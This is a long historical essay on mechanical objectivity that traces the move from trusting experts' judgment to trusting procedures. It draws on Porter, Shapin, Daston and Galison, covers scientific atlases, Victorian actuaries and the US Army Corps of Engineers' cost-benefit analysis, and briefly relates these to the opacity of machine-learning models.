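# Mechanical objectivity and the shift from expert judgment to trusted procedures

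## Trusting a person and trusting a procedure

Mechanical objectivity is the ideal of keeping personal judgment out of a result. People have pursued it with instruments that record automatically and with rules that everyone doing the work must follow. It is mainly a nineteenth-century ideal. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science notes that the modern sense of the word "objectivity" appeared in dictionaries of the major European languages only around 1850, roughly when scientists took up photography, self-registering instruments and the method of least squares (a formula for getting one best estimate from many measurements that disagree). Such methods later spread to engineering, medicine, the courts and government, where they took over many decisions that experts used to make. AI systems now make or advise on some of these decisions, and whether to trust them is partly an old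 question about trusting people and trusting procedures.

An expert judgment is a conclusion that rests on a trained person's assessment and does not follow fully from stated rules. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps meant to give the same result whoever carries it out. Either one could often settle the same question, such as how much tax a person owes. The usual procedure is to apply a tax code, using a form and some arithmetic. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) imagines a country that instead relies on "accountant-kings", experts with the power to tell each citizen what she ought to pay. Porter grants that they might do the better job, but he doubts that anyone would put up with them, because bills would vary sharply from place to place and people would soon suspect the assessors of abusing their power.

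Suppose a taxpayer thinks her bill is too high. She can ask the accountant-king for his reasons, and they may be good ones, since an expert can allow for a ruined harvest that no drafter of a code foresaw. But if he replies that in his judgment the figure is fair, she has nothing to check. She can only decide whether to believe him, and for that she needs to know his training, his record, who pays him and what he charged her neighbours. If the bill is set by a code, she doesn't need to know anything about the official. She can repeat the sum and, if it comes out differently, point to the line where he went wrong. But she can't get relief under the code for a hardship it doesn't list.

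### The gentleman's word

Seventeenth-century readers of a scientific report had no standard form from which to recompute the result. The Royal Society of London, which began meeting in 1660 to promote experiments, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, usually translated "on no man's word", but its fellows constantly relied on one another's word. The historian Steven Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, shows that they had to because most experiments took place in private houses. Robert Boyle, the leading English experimenter of the period, frequently named the witnesses to his trials but never named more than three. Everyone else learned of the result from a report and had to consider who was reporting it.

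In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin argues that the experimenters borrowed their answer from polite society. A gentleman had money of his own, so nobody was paying him to distort the truth, and he had honour to lose. Other gentlemen owed him belief, or at least silence, because contradicting him on a fact meant calling him a liar, and men fought duels over that. Shapin summarises the arrangement as "Gentlemen in, genuine knowledge out." The assistants who did nearly all the physical work in Boyle's laboratory were not given this trust because they took wages. One of them, Denis Papin, ran air-pump trials, wrote up the results and supplied some of the inferences, but Boyle published the work as its author.

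In 1667 the fellows of the Royal Society wanted to transfuse animal blood into a man and have him describe how it felt. They chose Arthur Coga, who was poor and possibly mad, because he had a Cambridge degree and they could therefore believe his account. When the philosopher Henry More denied one of Boyle's results on water pressure in the early 1670s, Boyle answered that the whole Society had seen the experiment and that the king had tried it himself, "very critically".

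Critics of Shapin reply that rank explains too little. Reviewing *A Social History of Truth* (1994) in the London Review of Books, the historian Keith Thomas thought that Shapin had gone beyond his evidence in presenting gentlemen as uniquely credible. Writers of the time associated candour with simple people as often as with the well-born, and courtiers were notorious for flattery. One of Shapin's examples is Boyle's treatment of deep-sea divers, who reported feeling no extra weight under water. Boyle set aside their reports in favour of a mathematician's, who had lowered pewter bottles into the sea and pulled them up with their sides squeezed in. Thomas points out that Boyle gave plausible reasons for doing so, and that he was right. Shapin himself records in a footnote that Boyle believed divers about the temperature of the deep sea.

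John Schuster (2020), in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*, restates a harsher critique that he first published with Alan Taylor in 1997. Schuster argues that gentlemen disagreed about church government, the constitution and the nature of matter, so nobody could have decided which gentleman to believe by a policy of believing gentlemen. He thinks Boyle accepted the reports that fitted his theory of matter as small particles in motion, and that the courteous language was secondary. Schuster has a good example in a Royal Society project on metals, run by Robert Hooke. Hooke held that when two metals mix, the particles of one slip into gaps in the other, so the alloy should be denser than the average of its ingredients. This was true of copper and tin, but an alloy of tin and lead came out too light. Hooke declared that such a result challenged Archimedes, meaning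 that it could not be right, and the fellows accepted this without question.

All this seriously weakens the claim that experimental science grew out of good manners. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that a reader who could not repeat an experiment had to judge the experimenter. In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, the historian Lorraine Daston (1992) found the same habit in Paris. When the Académie des Sciences repeatedly failed to reproduce the glowing barometers of the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, its secretary blamed the quirks of nature rather than doubt so eminent a man. The Académie also discounted many matching reports of stones falling from the sky because the witnesses were illiterate peasants, though the reports were correct.

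Trust of this kind also works badly among strangers. *The pharmakon of 'If'* (Wintroub, 2019), an essay on Shapin's book, describes the printed handbooks from which anyone could learn a gentleman's manners. It quotes contemporaries who complained that they could no longer tell who was a gentleman. Distance made the problem worse. Daston reports that by 1881 the medical journal *The Lancet* was reminding editors that foreign readers had no way to judge an author's character, even when his own colleagues knew he was incapable of reporting his observations truthfully.

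### Rules with and without discretion

For much of European history, rules could not replace judgment. In *Rules*, her history of the subject, Daston distinguishes thick rules from thin ones. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and whoever applies it must use discretion to work out how it bears on the case at hand. A thin rule can be applied without discretion. In her chess example, a modern rulebook gives only the bishop's moves, while rulebooks from several hundred years ago also described when to sacrifice a bishop for a knight, for instance when the opponent seemed attached to the knight.

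An abbot had to fit his monastery's general rule to particular circumstances. The Sydney Review of Books, discussing Daston's book, stresses that this discretion was part of the rule, not a departure from it. Modern rule-makers tend to see such discretion as room for whim. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, draws a rough comparison to the difference between common law, which judges build up case by case, and a written code.

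A procedure in the strict sense is a thin rule, and it gives everyone the same result only because it leaves them nothing to decide. The thinnest rules are algorithms, which must be so unambiguous that a machine can carry them out. If someone is told to add two given numbers, for example, the result is fixed.

Thin rules work only where the world is already orderly and tomorrow's cases resemble yesterday's. Very detailed rules also invite evasion. For almost five hundred years, the authorities of European cities regulated who could wear which sleeves, shoes and furs, and as soon as they banned one fashion, tailors invented another. Daston sees the same pattern in modern tax law. Porter describes how accountants stretch a loophole, officials respond with another volume of regulations, and the accountants look for ways around those too. Taxpayers may then need a professional to interpret the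 code.

In *Clues to a Hidden History*, the introduction to the book, Daston treats thick and thin rules as ends of a spectrum and denies that modernity drives societies inexorably towards the thin end. In a war or a pandemic, thin rules thicken very quickly. Porter similarly holds that rule-following is always a matter of degree, and he points to accountants, who conceal many judgments behind what look like routine sums. An outsider who hears that a result came from a procedure should still ask which steps required someone to choose.

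### Two senses of mechanical objectivity

Daston and Peter Galison, a historian of physics, trace experts' willingness to give up their discretion to the scientist's attitude to nature. In their account, scientists distrust their own urge to tidy, interpret and see what they hope to see, so they restrain themselves and let an instrument make the record. Their best-known evidence comes from scientific atlases, whose makers turned from idealised drawings to photographs. The pulse is a simpler example. A practised physician could learn a great deal with a finger on the wrist, but the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey complained that the physician could not describe the sensation well enough to give anyone else the same knowledge. Marey campaigned to replace the finger with a recording instrument. Daston adds that a nurse or a low-paid technician could then stand in for the experienced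 doctor.

In Porter's account, experts tie themselves to rules because outsiders with power over them do not trust them. The strictest rules appear in weak or exposed professions, while confident professions mostly manage without them. Porter's cases include government engineers whose political rivals attacked their estimates. An expert who has followed the rule can tell a hostile committee that anybody else would have reached the same figure. Daston calls something close to this "aperspectival objectivity", the removal of whatever is peculiar to one observer so that results can pass between strangers. Marey's instrument served that purpose too, so the two senses of objectivity are easy to confuse.

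Company accounts can be objective in one sense but not the other. American regulators press firms and their auditors to use standard categories and report the numbers without interpretation, and auditors generally keep their own opinion of the firm out of the printed statement. Porter observes that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, and that a firm close to bankruptcy may show a very favourable balance sheet. Such accounts are objective in his sense, since the auditor obeyed every rule. They are not objective in Daston and Galison's sense, because the regulator decided beforehand what could appear in them by fixing the categories. A pulse curve has the opposite defect. Nobody touched it up, but it comes with no rule for reaching a diagnosis, so two doctors may read it differently.

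Neither sense amounts to truth. Galison (2015) notes that scientists' ambition to restrain themselves conflicted with accuracy, reproducibility and sometimes truth. For example, when astronomers standardised their reports, they stopped mentioning details that could have helped readers, such as a wobbling telescope or an observer's head cold.

### Four questions to ask of a method

Calling a method objective therefore leaves out a good deal. An outsider deciding whether to rely on a method can ask four questions about it.

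1. Can an outsider inspect and follow the steps? This is transparency.
2. Does the same case get the same answer, whoever handles it? This is consistency.
3. Who answers for an error? There is accountability where somebody must give reasons for the decision and can suffer a sanction for it.
4. Can anyone check the results against outcomes? Validation is the testing of a method by comparing its outputs with known outcomes, whether or not anybody understands how it works.

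The answers to the four questions vary independently. A tax code does well on transparency and consistency, and an official who misapplies it must answer on appeal. The fourth question doesn't apply, because there is no true tax bill to compare with the one issued and, as Porter says, nobody has discovered a formula for the just amount. A physician taking a pulse is almost the reverse case. Nobody can follow how he reaches his diagnosis, and a colleague might feel something different, but a sceptic could record his diagnoses and check them against what happened to the patients. The misleading balance sheet does well on transparency and consistency, but the firm's collapse shows that it gave a false picture. Boyle and his friends staked their honour on their reports, which made them accountable to a degree, but a code under which doubters risk a duel also protects liars.

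Porter remarks that very few American shareholders can read the accounts they receive in the post, and that most people don't have a good grasp of the mathematics behind the statistical tests that social scientists and medical researchers use. A procedure is transparent to these people only in the sense that they could hire someone of their own choosing to go through its steps.

A process is opaque when no person can follow its steps well enough to see why it gave its result, so hiring somebody to do so would not help. This differs from secrecy, where somebody knows and will not tell. Human experts can come close to being opaque. In his memorial addresses for celebrated physicians, the naturalist Georges Cuvier admitted that the causes of their cures were inscrutable to anyone who could not enter the physician's most intimate thoughts. A machine can be opaque in another way. Daston counts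 machine-learning algorithms, which derive their settings from past data, among the thin rules. This is a fair description of how they run, since a computer carries out each step without discretion. But the taxpayer trusted her thin rule because she could redo the sum and see where the figure came from. A large machine-learning model may contain billions of numerical settings, and someone who repeated every multiplication would get the same answer without learning why.

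## Scientific atlases: from idealised drawings to photographs to trained judgment

A scientific atlas is a book of pictures that teaches people in a field what its objects look like, such as bones, orchids or the tracks of subatomic particles. The mapmaker Gerard Mercator first used the word "atlas" in 1596, for his map of the world. The word later came to mean a very large size of drawing paper and then, in the mid-nineteenth century, the oversized volumes of plates that accompanied scientific texts. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) and, at greater length, their book *Objectivity* (2007) use atlases to trace how scientists came to distrust their own judgment.

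One purpose of an atlas is to standardise the objects of a science. No two livers are quite alike, and anatomists can't compare findings if each has a different liver in mind, so the atlas gives them one to share. The other purpose is to standardise the observers. A beginner who has studied the plates learns to see a healthy liver as typical and a liver with hepatitis as a deviation, as does everyone else who uses the same atlas. Pathologists had a further reason to want pictures. Jean Cruveilhier, who published an atlas of diseased organs in Paris between 1829 and 1835, pointed out that a rare case might never recur. An organ preserved in alcohol changes shape and colour, and few people get to see it.

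The maker of an atlas therefore has to decide which specimen to show, which side to show it from and whether to correct its faults. Printing every specimen would leave the reader no better off than in the dissecting room. Daston and Galison sort the ways makers have handled these choices since the eighteenth century into three ideals, which they call truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment.

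### A skeleton better than any real one

In 1747 Bernhard Siegfried Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published some of the most influential anatomical plates of the eighteenth century. To make them accurate, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of its hips and collarbones against those of a very thin man who stood naked beside it.

Albinus also worried that an artist drawing a skeleton from close up would distort its outer parts, because he would see only the middle straight on. Ambrosio (2015) describes Albinus's solution in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation*. Albinus put a grid with squares 7.3 centimetres across in front of the skeleton. The artist, Jan Wandelaar, stood about 12.5 metres away and copied the outline square by square onto paper with a matching grid. A second grid, with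 squares a tenth of that size, let him add the detail in the proportions he would have seen from the far position. Historians still disagree about exactly how Albinus used the second grid.

The finished plates show an idealised version of the skeleton that stood behind the grids. Albinus had picked a male skeleton of middle height, well proportioned and without deformity. Where it still fell short, he "mended" it in the drawing, as a painter leaves out a blemish on a handsome face. He claimed that the result was both exact and more perfect, which looks contradictory today, because he thought that the perfect skeleton was as real as any particular one. He also thought that only an anatomist with long experience of particular skeletons could draw it. This ideal is called truth-to-nature, in which a knowledgeable observer selects specimens and corrects their flaws to show the underlying type.

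Goethe, a naturalist as well as a poet, developed a theory of the ideal. He sketched an archetypal plant that matched no actual plant but from which he thought one could derive all the higher ones. He saw this as a way to find the real pattern in nature, not as indulging his imagination. A single observation, he wrote, depends on the observer's mood, the light, the weather and a thousand other circumstances, so one had to distil the pattern from a long series of cases. Goethe relied on judgment to correct for the quirks of one observer on one day, which his successors came to blame on judgment itself.

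Before photography, some anatomists already drew individual specimens and some used mechanical aids, so the lack of cameras alone does not explain why anatomists idealised. William Cheselden and William Hunter used these methods and were not embarrassed to use their own judgment too. For his 1733 book on bones, Cheselden had his artists trace from a camera obscura, a device that projects an image of an object onto paper, but he posed the skeletons himself and corrected the artists' lines with pencil and needle. Hunter's 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb showed the bodies of particular women. He admitted that a figure combined from several bodies could be more precise, but preferred the single portrait, partly for its elegance. He also filled a womb with spirits to restore the shape he guessed it had when he first opened the abdomen.

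Like the taxpayer who has to believe the accountant-king, the reader of such an atlas had to trust the anatomist. He could not tell whether the anatomist had removed an accident of one specimen or something that mattered. Albinus, for instance, assumed that a perfect skeleton would be male. By 1869 Walter Fitch, who illustrated many Victorian books on plants, was joking about the problem in print. He warned other artists that orchids vary a great deal, and that if they drew an odd one faithfully, some authority might tell them the plant was impossible, since it might upset a favourite theory.

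### The Auto-Splash

The English physicist Arthur Worthington discovered that he had been unintentionally idealising the splashes he drew. *Objectivity 0.1* (2011), a reader's notes on Daston and Galison's book, describes his early method. He let drops of milk or mercury fall on a glass plate in a dark room, lit the splash with a spark, and drew the image that the flash left on his eye. The splashes in his drawings were symmetrical. He later photographed splashes, and in a lecture at the Royal Institution in May 1894, published the next year as *The Splash of a Drop*, he showed that the photographs did not match his old drawings. The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)* quotes his explanation that the observer's mind is full of an ideal splash, or "Auto-Splash", "whose perfection may never be actually realized".

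Worthington considered the ideal splash in his head a fault in himself, whereas Albinus would have welcomed it and thought that years of watching drops qualified him to draw it. Worthington's next book on the subject, *A Study of Splashes* (1908), has 197 illustrations from instantaneous photographs. Images of snowflakes changed in the same way. Eighteenth-century artists drew them as perfectly symmetrical, but collections of photographs show that real ones never are, according to a review of *Objectivity* in *American Scientist* (2008).

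A scientist could follow the new ideal without a camera. Galison, in *Objectivity in Science* (2015, edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou), gives the example of Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist who published an atlas of drawings in the 1850s. Funke saw yellow-tinged edges and bent corners on his specimens through his microscope. He knew that the lenses and the preparation had caused both, but he drew them anyway, which an eighteenth-century anatomist would have thought incompetent.

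Marey's recording instruments, which drew without a human hand, recorded more than the pulse. One portable model could trace the heartbeat, breathing and muscle contractions, each as a curve. In 1878 Marey predicted that such curves would soon replace words wherever scientists had a movement or a change of state to describe. He called them the "language of the phenomena themselves" and thought they would work equally well for a heartbeat and a downturn in trade. He also believed that if a researcher wrongly connected two quantities, the graph would be visibly incoherent and the researcher would know to stop.

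### Restraint as a duty

Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity a moral ideal because scientists wrote about interpretation as a temptation and restraint as a virtue. Atlas makers had always supervised their artists, and in the second half of the nineteenth century they began to supervise themselves as well. The German eye specialist Hermann Pagenstecher and his co-author confessed in 1875 that they were well aware of how often their own ideas had slipped into their pictures, and they deliberately left theoretical conclusions out of the text. Two years later the pathologist Rudolf Virchow told a congress that he had spent thirty years trying to rid himself of his subjective side, and that each year he discovered more of it.

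When a scientist gave in to the temptation to tidy a picture, his colleagues could see it as a defect of character as well as a technical error, and blame impatience, laziness or fondness for his own theories. This helps to explain the prestige of machines, which the mathematician Charles Babbage recommended as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". A camera has no such impulses to restrain, which made it attractive to people who doubted their own self-control.

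The sacrifices atlas makers accepted are the best evidence that they were pursuing more than accuracy. In 1927 Erwin Christeller published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in which he advised other anatomists to send their preparations to the publisher for purely mechanical reproduction. He granted that drawings had many advantages over photographs and that his own colour process was crude. He removed dust and cracks from the images but left the frayed edges of the tissue, because he felt obliged to show the limits of his technique. Alexander Bruce's atlas of the spinal cord (1901) has no lines or marks on the plates to show where the cells are, because Bruce thought it better not to interfere with them.

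A student could learn little from plates like these without someone to explain them. Photographs of the period lacked colour, were often blurred, and were full of details the student would not find in his own specimen. A good drawing would often have been a better guide. Daston and Galison argue that atlas makers accepted these losses because any touching-up would have aroused suspicion, and that people who only wanted a close likeness would not have accepted them.

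### What the camera left to decide

Someone still had to choose what to photograph. Johannes Sobotta, a leading German anatomist, took most of the tissue for his microscopic atlas of 1902 from two hanged men, because it was fresh. He had an artist draw from photographs. To avoid reproducing every accidental flaw in the preparations, he cut up enlarged photographs of two or three preparations for some figures and combined the pieces into one picture for the artist to follow. Sobotta assured his readers that this left the artist "no possibility for subjective alterations", which may be true, but Sobotta himself had chosen the pieces.

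Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, ran into a similar difficulty with exposure. In 1878 he proposed to find the typical face of a criminal without relying on an artist, by photographing a series of portraits one after another on the same plate. Shared features would come out strongly and the rest would blur. Galton praised the "mechanical precision" of the result. But he had decided who belonged in the group, and he could give some portraits more weight by exposing them for longer. For a family average, he suggested setting each relative's exposure time by how closely they were related.

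Retouching was another choice. The German radiologist Rudolf Grashey disapproved of it, yet he drew missing outlines on a few of his X-rays and told the reader where. Art photographers of the 1890s retouched freely and thought scientists naive for believing that a camera could work without a person's choices. In a sarcastic 1903 article quoted by Ambrosio, the photographer Edward Steichen imagined a machine that would wander the countryside, choose its own subject, then develop and frame the picture, leaving the photographer only to collect the medal.

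By 1900 patients were bringing X-ray pictures to court in malpractice suits against American surgeons, and jurors tended to assume that a photograph could not be wrong. This worried the surgeons because they knew that an operator who moved the tube, the plate or the patient could make a badly set bone look much worse than it was. One New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to testify where all three had been during the exposure. A picture meant to make testimony unnecessary therefore needed witnesses, much as Robert Boyle's air-pump trials had. The American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves.

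Even a properly made photograph was not easy to understand. *Photography as Science*, an article on Worthington, points out that he could control his apparatus only from outside, since the recording took place in total darkness. He then had to convert what was on the plate into information about splashes.

### The seeing eye

Grashey finished his atlas of normal X-rays in 1905, and it went through six printings by 1939. His main problem was how to show doctors what is normal. Some parts of the body leave no trace on an X-ray, some marks on an X-ray correspond to nothing an anatomist can find by dissection, and healthy bones vary a good deal. Albinus would have drawn one ideal skull and left doctors to compare their patients with it. Grashey printed only pictures of individuals, and no individual shows where normal variation ends and disease begins. He therefore included many examples, especially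 of rare but harmless variants. He compared these pictures to wanted posters and meant them to keep doctors from mistaking such variants for illness.

This left readers to make the judgments that the atlas maker had declined to make. In a 1901 work on fossils called graptolites, the British palaeontologists Gertrude Elles and Ethel Wood wrote that they wanted figures to show each fossil's imperfections, if possible by mechanical means, so that readers could judge the descriptions for themselves. But readers had to learn how to judge such pictures, and by the middle of the twentieth century atlas makers had begun to treat teaching them as their main task.

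Frederic and Erna Gibbs made the clearest case for trained judgment in their 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. They hoped to train readers to see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find, and they openly said that these readers would then diagnose from "subjective criteria". They recommended measurements wherever possible, but they compared reading complex patterns to telling members of two ethnic groups apart by sight, which they claimed people often do better than any single measurement or group of measurements could. In their view, nobody was competent without a "seeing eye" that came from complete familiarity with the material.

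They were speaking from experience, and claimed at most that trained readers did better than the indices available in 1941. But physicists who photographed particle tracks took the same view. The British physicist Patrick Blackett wrote in 1952 that a researcher must learn to recognise every known type of event quickly in order to notice a new one. Astronomers trained staff to read the lines in stellar spectra, the bands into which an instrument spreads a star's light. In their 2007 book, Daston and Galison call this ideal trained judgment, meaning interpretation by people who have learned to see patterns that no rule captures.

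Trained judgment and Albinus's method both relied on an experienced eye, but Galison separates them by the kind of person each required. The ideal observer of the eighteenth century was a genius or sage who could see behind appearances, while the ideal observer of the twentieth was an expert made by long and careful training. Anyone with patience and a copy of the Gibbses' atlas could start training their eye. A hospital could also test whether the training had worked by giving two readers the same unlabelled tracings and counting how often they sorted them alike. Albinus's judgment could not be tested this way, because if another anatomist had mended a skeleton differently, nobody could have shown which of them had found the true type.

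However, agreement between readers only tests consistency, because two people who studied the same atlas may have learned the same mistake from it. Validation would mean comparing their readings with the findings of surgery or an autopsy, or with the later course of the illness. Trained judgment also isn't very transparent, because a reader who recognises a disease at a glance often can't list the features they recognised it by.

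### Three ideals in use at once

Each new ideal joined the older ones without replacing them. Galison describes the age of truth-to-nature as continuing in some ways to the present, and field guides to birds support his view. Many still use Albinus's method, showing a composite of the species painted by an artist. Daston and Galison quote one defender of painted guides, who argues that an artist can remove clutter and show the identifying marks to best advantage, while a photograph records one fleeting instant. The makers of the Audubon Society's guide chose photographs because, they said, these were closer to what the eye usually sees. American Scientist reports that scientists in other fields prefer trained illustrators to photographs for mapping the Moon's surface or diagramming damage to the brain.

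This overlap makes the neat sequence of periods easy to attack. Hunter was portraying individual bodies in 1774, Sobotta was assembling composites in 1902, and Galton used a camera to pursue something close to the old ideal type. The dates also vary. The 1992 essay puts the emergence of mechanical objectivity in the mid-nineteenth century, while the summary of Galison's article *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) gives 1830 to 1930 as the years in which atlases helped define it. Daston and Galison reply that they never meant sharp boundaries, and compare the change to an avalanche, with a few scattered cases at first and then a great many. That is a reasonable way to describe a change of habit, but it means that no single counterexample can refute them. Only a count of atlases could show how general the change was. They did not attempt one, and said in 1992 that they were not offering a comprehensive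 survey.

A second criticism concerns their reliance on atlases. The *American Scientist* review points out that scientists also pursued objectivity through statistics, which other historians have shown to be just as important. Daston and Galison accept that theirs is a partial history. Galison says they chose atlases because these form a large and nearly continuous body of work across many sciences. Their 1992 essay adds that an atlas maker has to characterise things while trying not to interpret them, so the strain of restraint is especially visible in his work. This is a good reason to study atlases, but also to be careful about generalising from them, because chemists and physicists who had no typical specimen to choose may have felt much less of that strain.

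Ambrosio thinks Daston and Galison's account gives artists too small a part. A rhinoceros stands behind two of Albinus's ideal skeletons, and she traces how it got there. Albinus's artist, Wandelaar, had been drawing rhinoceroses for twenty years. In 1727 a publisher hired him to copy an old picture of an armoured rhinoceros with one horn on its nose and a small false one on its shoulders. He copied it but added a second drawing that followed the author's written description, with smooth skin and two horns. The rhinoceros in Albinus's plates was a real one called Clara, who had arrived in Leiden in 1741, and she is the only identifiable individual in an atlas of perfect types. Ambrosio concludes that artists sometimes resisted the scientists' standards and helped to change them. Her argument gives artists a larger part in Daston and Galison's history but leaves their three ideals largely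 intact.

The most serious dispute is about motives, since some historians doubt that conscience mattered as much to mechanical objectivity as Daston and Galison suggest. Pickstone (2009), in *The disunities of representation*, remarks in a note that virtue could bring rewards. Chemists and physicists who checked their accounts against accurate measurements learned to look for "residuals", small remaining differences that could lead to a discovery. A scientist might leave his data alone for that reason, without feeling guilty about his imagination. Jennifer Tucker's *Nature Exposed* (2005), a history of Victorian scientific photography, shows that people often decided whether to trust a photograph by asking who had made it and how, suggesting that they still had to judge the photographer.

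Some of Daston and Galison's evidence suggests that scientists were also trying to convince an audience. Christeller preferred photographs as a "means of proof", which suggests that he had sceptical colleagues in mind as well as his own weaknesses. Daston and Galison accept part of this, writing that scientists' displays of humility helped to persuade an increasingly secular public to give them some of the authority that priests had held. They also distinguish the surgeons, who feared being deceived by other people, from the researchers, who feared deceiving themselves. The surgeons' case is closer to Porter's account of experts under pressure from outsiders. For the researchers, the evidence is mostly prefaces and speeches, which are reliable evidence of what a scientist was supposed to feel in 1880 but weaker evidence of what he did feel.

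## Cost-benefit analysis and actuarial rules: why distrusted officials turned to numbers

Officials who decide where to build a dam, or who certify that an insurance company is sound, handle other people's money, and those people can object. Porter's explanation of mechanical objectivity starts from this problem. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that strict quantification grows out of political and social pressure and is not inherent in science. He writes that objectivity "names a set of strategies for dealing with distance and distrust" (quoted in Centemeri).

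Discretion is a kind of power, and experts generally like having it. They keep it as long as the people who can overrule them trust their judgment. When a legislature or rival agency stops trusting it, experts turn to numbers calculated by rule. Critics then challenge whatever the rule leaves open, such as which benefits to count, and the experts have to add more rules. They still take part in the decision, but with much less freedom.

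Porter calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Economists may work close to the centre of government because everyone assumes they add nothing of their own, and a critic damages them by showing they have been creative.

In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accountancy argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public should rely on professional judgment. They largely lost, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter grants that accountants would use numbers anyway, since "where there is money there are bound to be numbers", but he wants to explain why they ended up with almost nothing except numbers, calculated by rule. The converse of his thesis is that experts with a secure position should calculate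 more freely, and two of his three main cases are about such experts.

### Actuaries before Parliament

An actuary uses death rates and interest rates to work out what a life insurance company must charge and hold in reserve. Customers pay premiums for decades before most of the claims fall due, so a company heading for ruin can look prosperous for years. In March 1853 the minister James Wilson, who was suspicious of these companies, asked the House of Commons for an inquiry into them. Hansard's *Assurance Associations*, the printed record of the debate, records him reading out an official's account of four men "without credit, character, or education" who had invented a company with £1 million of capital and cheated the public of more than £200,000 in about four years.

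Parliament had responded to frauds like this one with an Act of 1844, which made companies register and submit a yearly balance sheet. Wilson complained that companies evaded both duties. Promoters had announced 335 new insurance offices since the Act, and 59 still existed. Twenty-five offices had taken £462,032 in premiums in the past year and spent £375,300 on management. He said many of the balance sheets were so obscure that no actuary could work out a company's condition from them. Leading actuaries did not even agree about death rates. An official who certified the rates of friendly societies, the mutual insurance clubs of working people, told a House of Lords committee that the tables of four well-known actuaries differed materially.

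Despite this distrust, Parliament did not impose a fixed method of calculation. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of Porter's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the actuaries and accountants skilfully deflected the government's attempts to standardise insurers' accounts. They told Parliament to rely on their skill and judgment, argued that too much openness could alarm the public needlessly, and proposed that companies and officials settle matters through private understandings.

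The inquiry went well for them. *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, in the journal of the Institute of Actuaries, noted with satisfaction that the committee's recommendations matched the Institute's resolutions almost exactly. The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance*, published that September, reported that the committee had expected to find companies generally unsound but had found fraud in only a few notorious cases. No company had yet failed to pay a lawful policy. The magazine concluded that cautious customers were a better safeguard than a statute, which might make them less careful.

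Parliament became stricter after the Albert, a large life insurer, collapsed in 1869. An 1870 Act required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances at intervals and to send the Board of Trade a summary in a prescribed form. The Spectator welcomed the first official report based on these returns because an ordinary man could at last use it to choose an insurer. But each company could still choose which death rates and interest rate to assume, as long as it disclosed them. In *'Freedom with Publicity'*, a history of British insurance regulation, Booth (2007) finds that this generally liberal system had wide support, particularly among actuaries, and that it probably made it harder for new companies to enter the market.

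Actuaries went on defending their discretion. In 1888 Bailey, Hardy and King, who had all held office in the Institute of Actuaries, answered questions from New Zealand about a life insurance scheme. In *Joint Opinion upon the Foregoing Case*, they advised that the method of sharing out a surplus should be open to change at each valuation, and that policyholders would do best if the governing body had complete discretion.

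Distrust in the 1850s led to an inquiry, and a later scandal led to compulsory disclosure, but actuaries kept relying on their own judgment after both. In Porter's account, they could do so because they were gentlemen dealing with other gentlemen, in a country that preferred to regulate informally. If this plausible explanation is right, suspicion forces experts to adopt rules only when the suspicious party has the power and persistence to insist on them.

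### Engineers who could overrule their own sums

The French state's engineers of bridges and roads, the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, were more secure than the actuaries. According to *The engineer as judge*, French engineers took up both calculus and political economy towards the end of the eighteenth century, which together allowed them to present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest. In the nineteenth century they came from the École Polytechnique, which chose its students by a highly competitive examination, and the best graduates could expect a career at the top of the state.

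They were also better economists than the Americans who later made cost-benefit analysis famous. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, argued that a bridge's value to the public should be measured by the most each user would pay to cross it, rather than by the tolls it collects. If one traveller would pay up to five francs and another up to one, the bridge is worth six francs to them, even if neither pays anything. Economists still define the benefits of public works roughly this way.

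Dupuit's corps had the theory and enough mathematicians to apply it, but in Porter's account its members did not use a formula to choose the route of a canal or railway. Senior engineers discussed a proposal among themselves, weighing estimates of cost and traffic against considerations that nobody had quantified, such as the needs of the army or of a neglected district. They could reject the option with the best figures without scandal, because few people outside the corps could demand that they follow the figures.

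The social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who had trained as a state mining engineer, viewed numbers much as Porter does. He wrote in 1885 that a country with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needs statistics, because its rulers grow up learning to govern and can do it almost by instinct. But in his own time, people with no practical experience could rise to high office, and he thought statistics might partly make up for their inexperience, though he considered them a poor substitute for deep understanding.

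### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds harbours, river channels and flood defences. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* starts in the 1920s, when people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone and it had little need to standardise its methods. Members of the congressional committees that supervised it wanted projects for their own districts, so they did not ask awkward questions.

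In 1927 Congress told the Corps to survey every major river basin in the country. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) reports that over the next decade the Corps included some figures for benefits and costs in these surveys, to impose discipline on its own growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then made this a legal requirement by allowing the Corps to recommend a flood-control project only if its benefits, whoever received them, exceeded its costs. Porter has called the Act a heroic attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

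The test had little effect at first because no law specified how to count benefits. But the Act also funded far more construction, which electricity companies and railways opposed. The electricity companies thought the government had no business selling power from public dams, and the railways felt the same about canals that carried freight. Neither could easily persuade Congress that dams and canals were wrong in principle, so they attacked the Corps's calculations. The electricity companies said the Corps had overvalued its power by ignoring how demand rises and falls over the day. The railways sent representatives to hearings that had previously been friendly and made the Corps explain how it sampled shippers, how it forecast traffic and what interest rate it assumed. These challenges seldom stopped a project, but an engineer who had been made to justify his interest rate in public could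 hardly say next time that it was a matter for his judgment.

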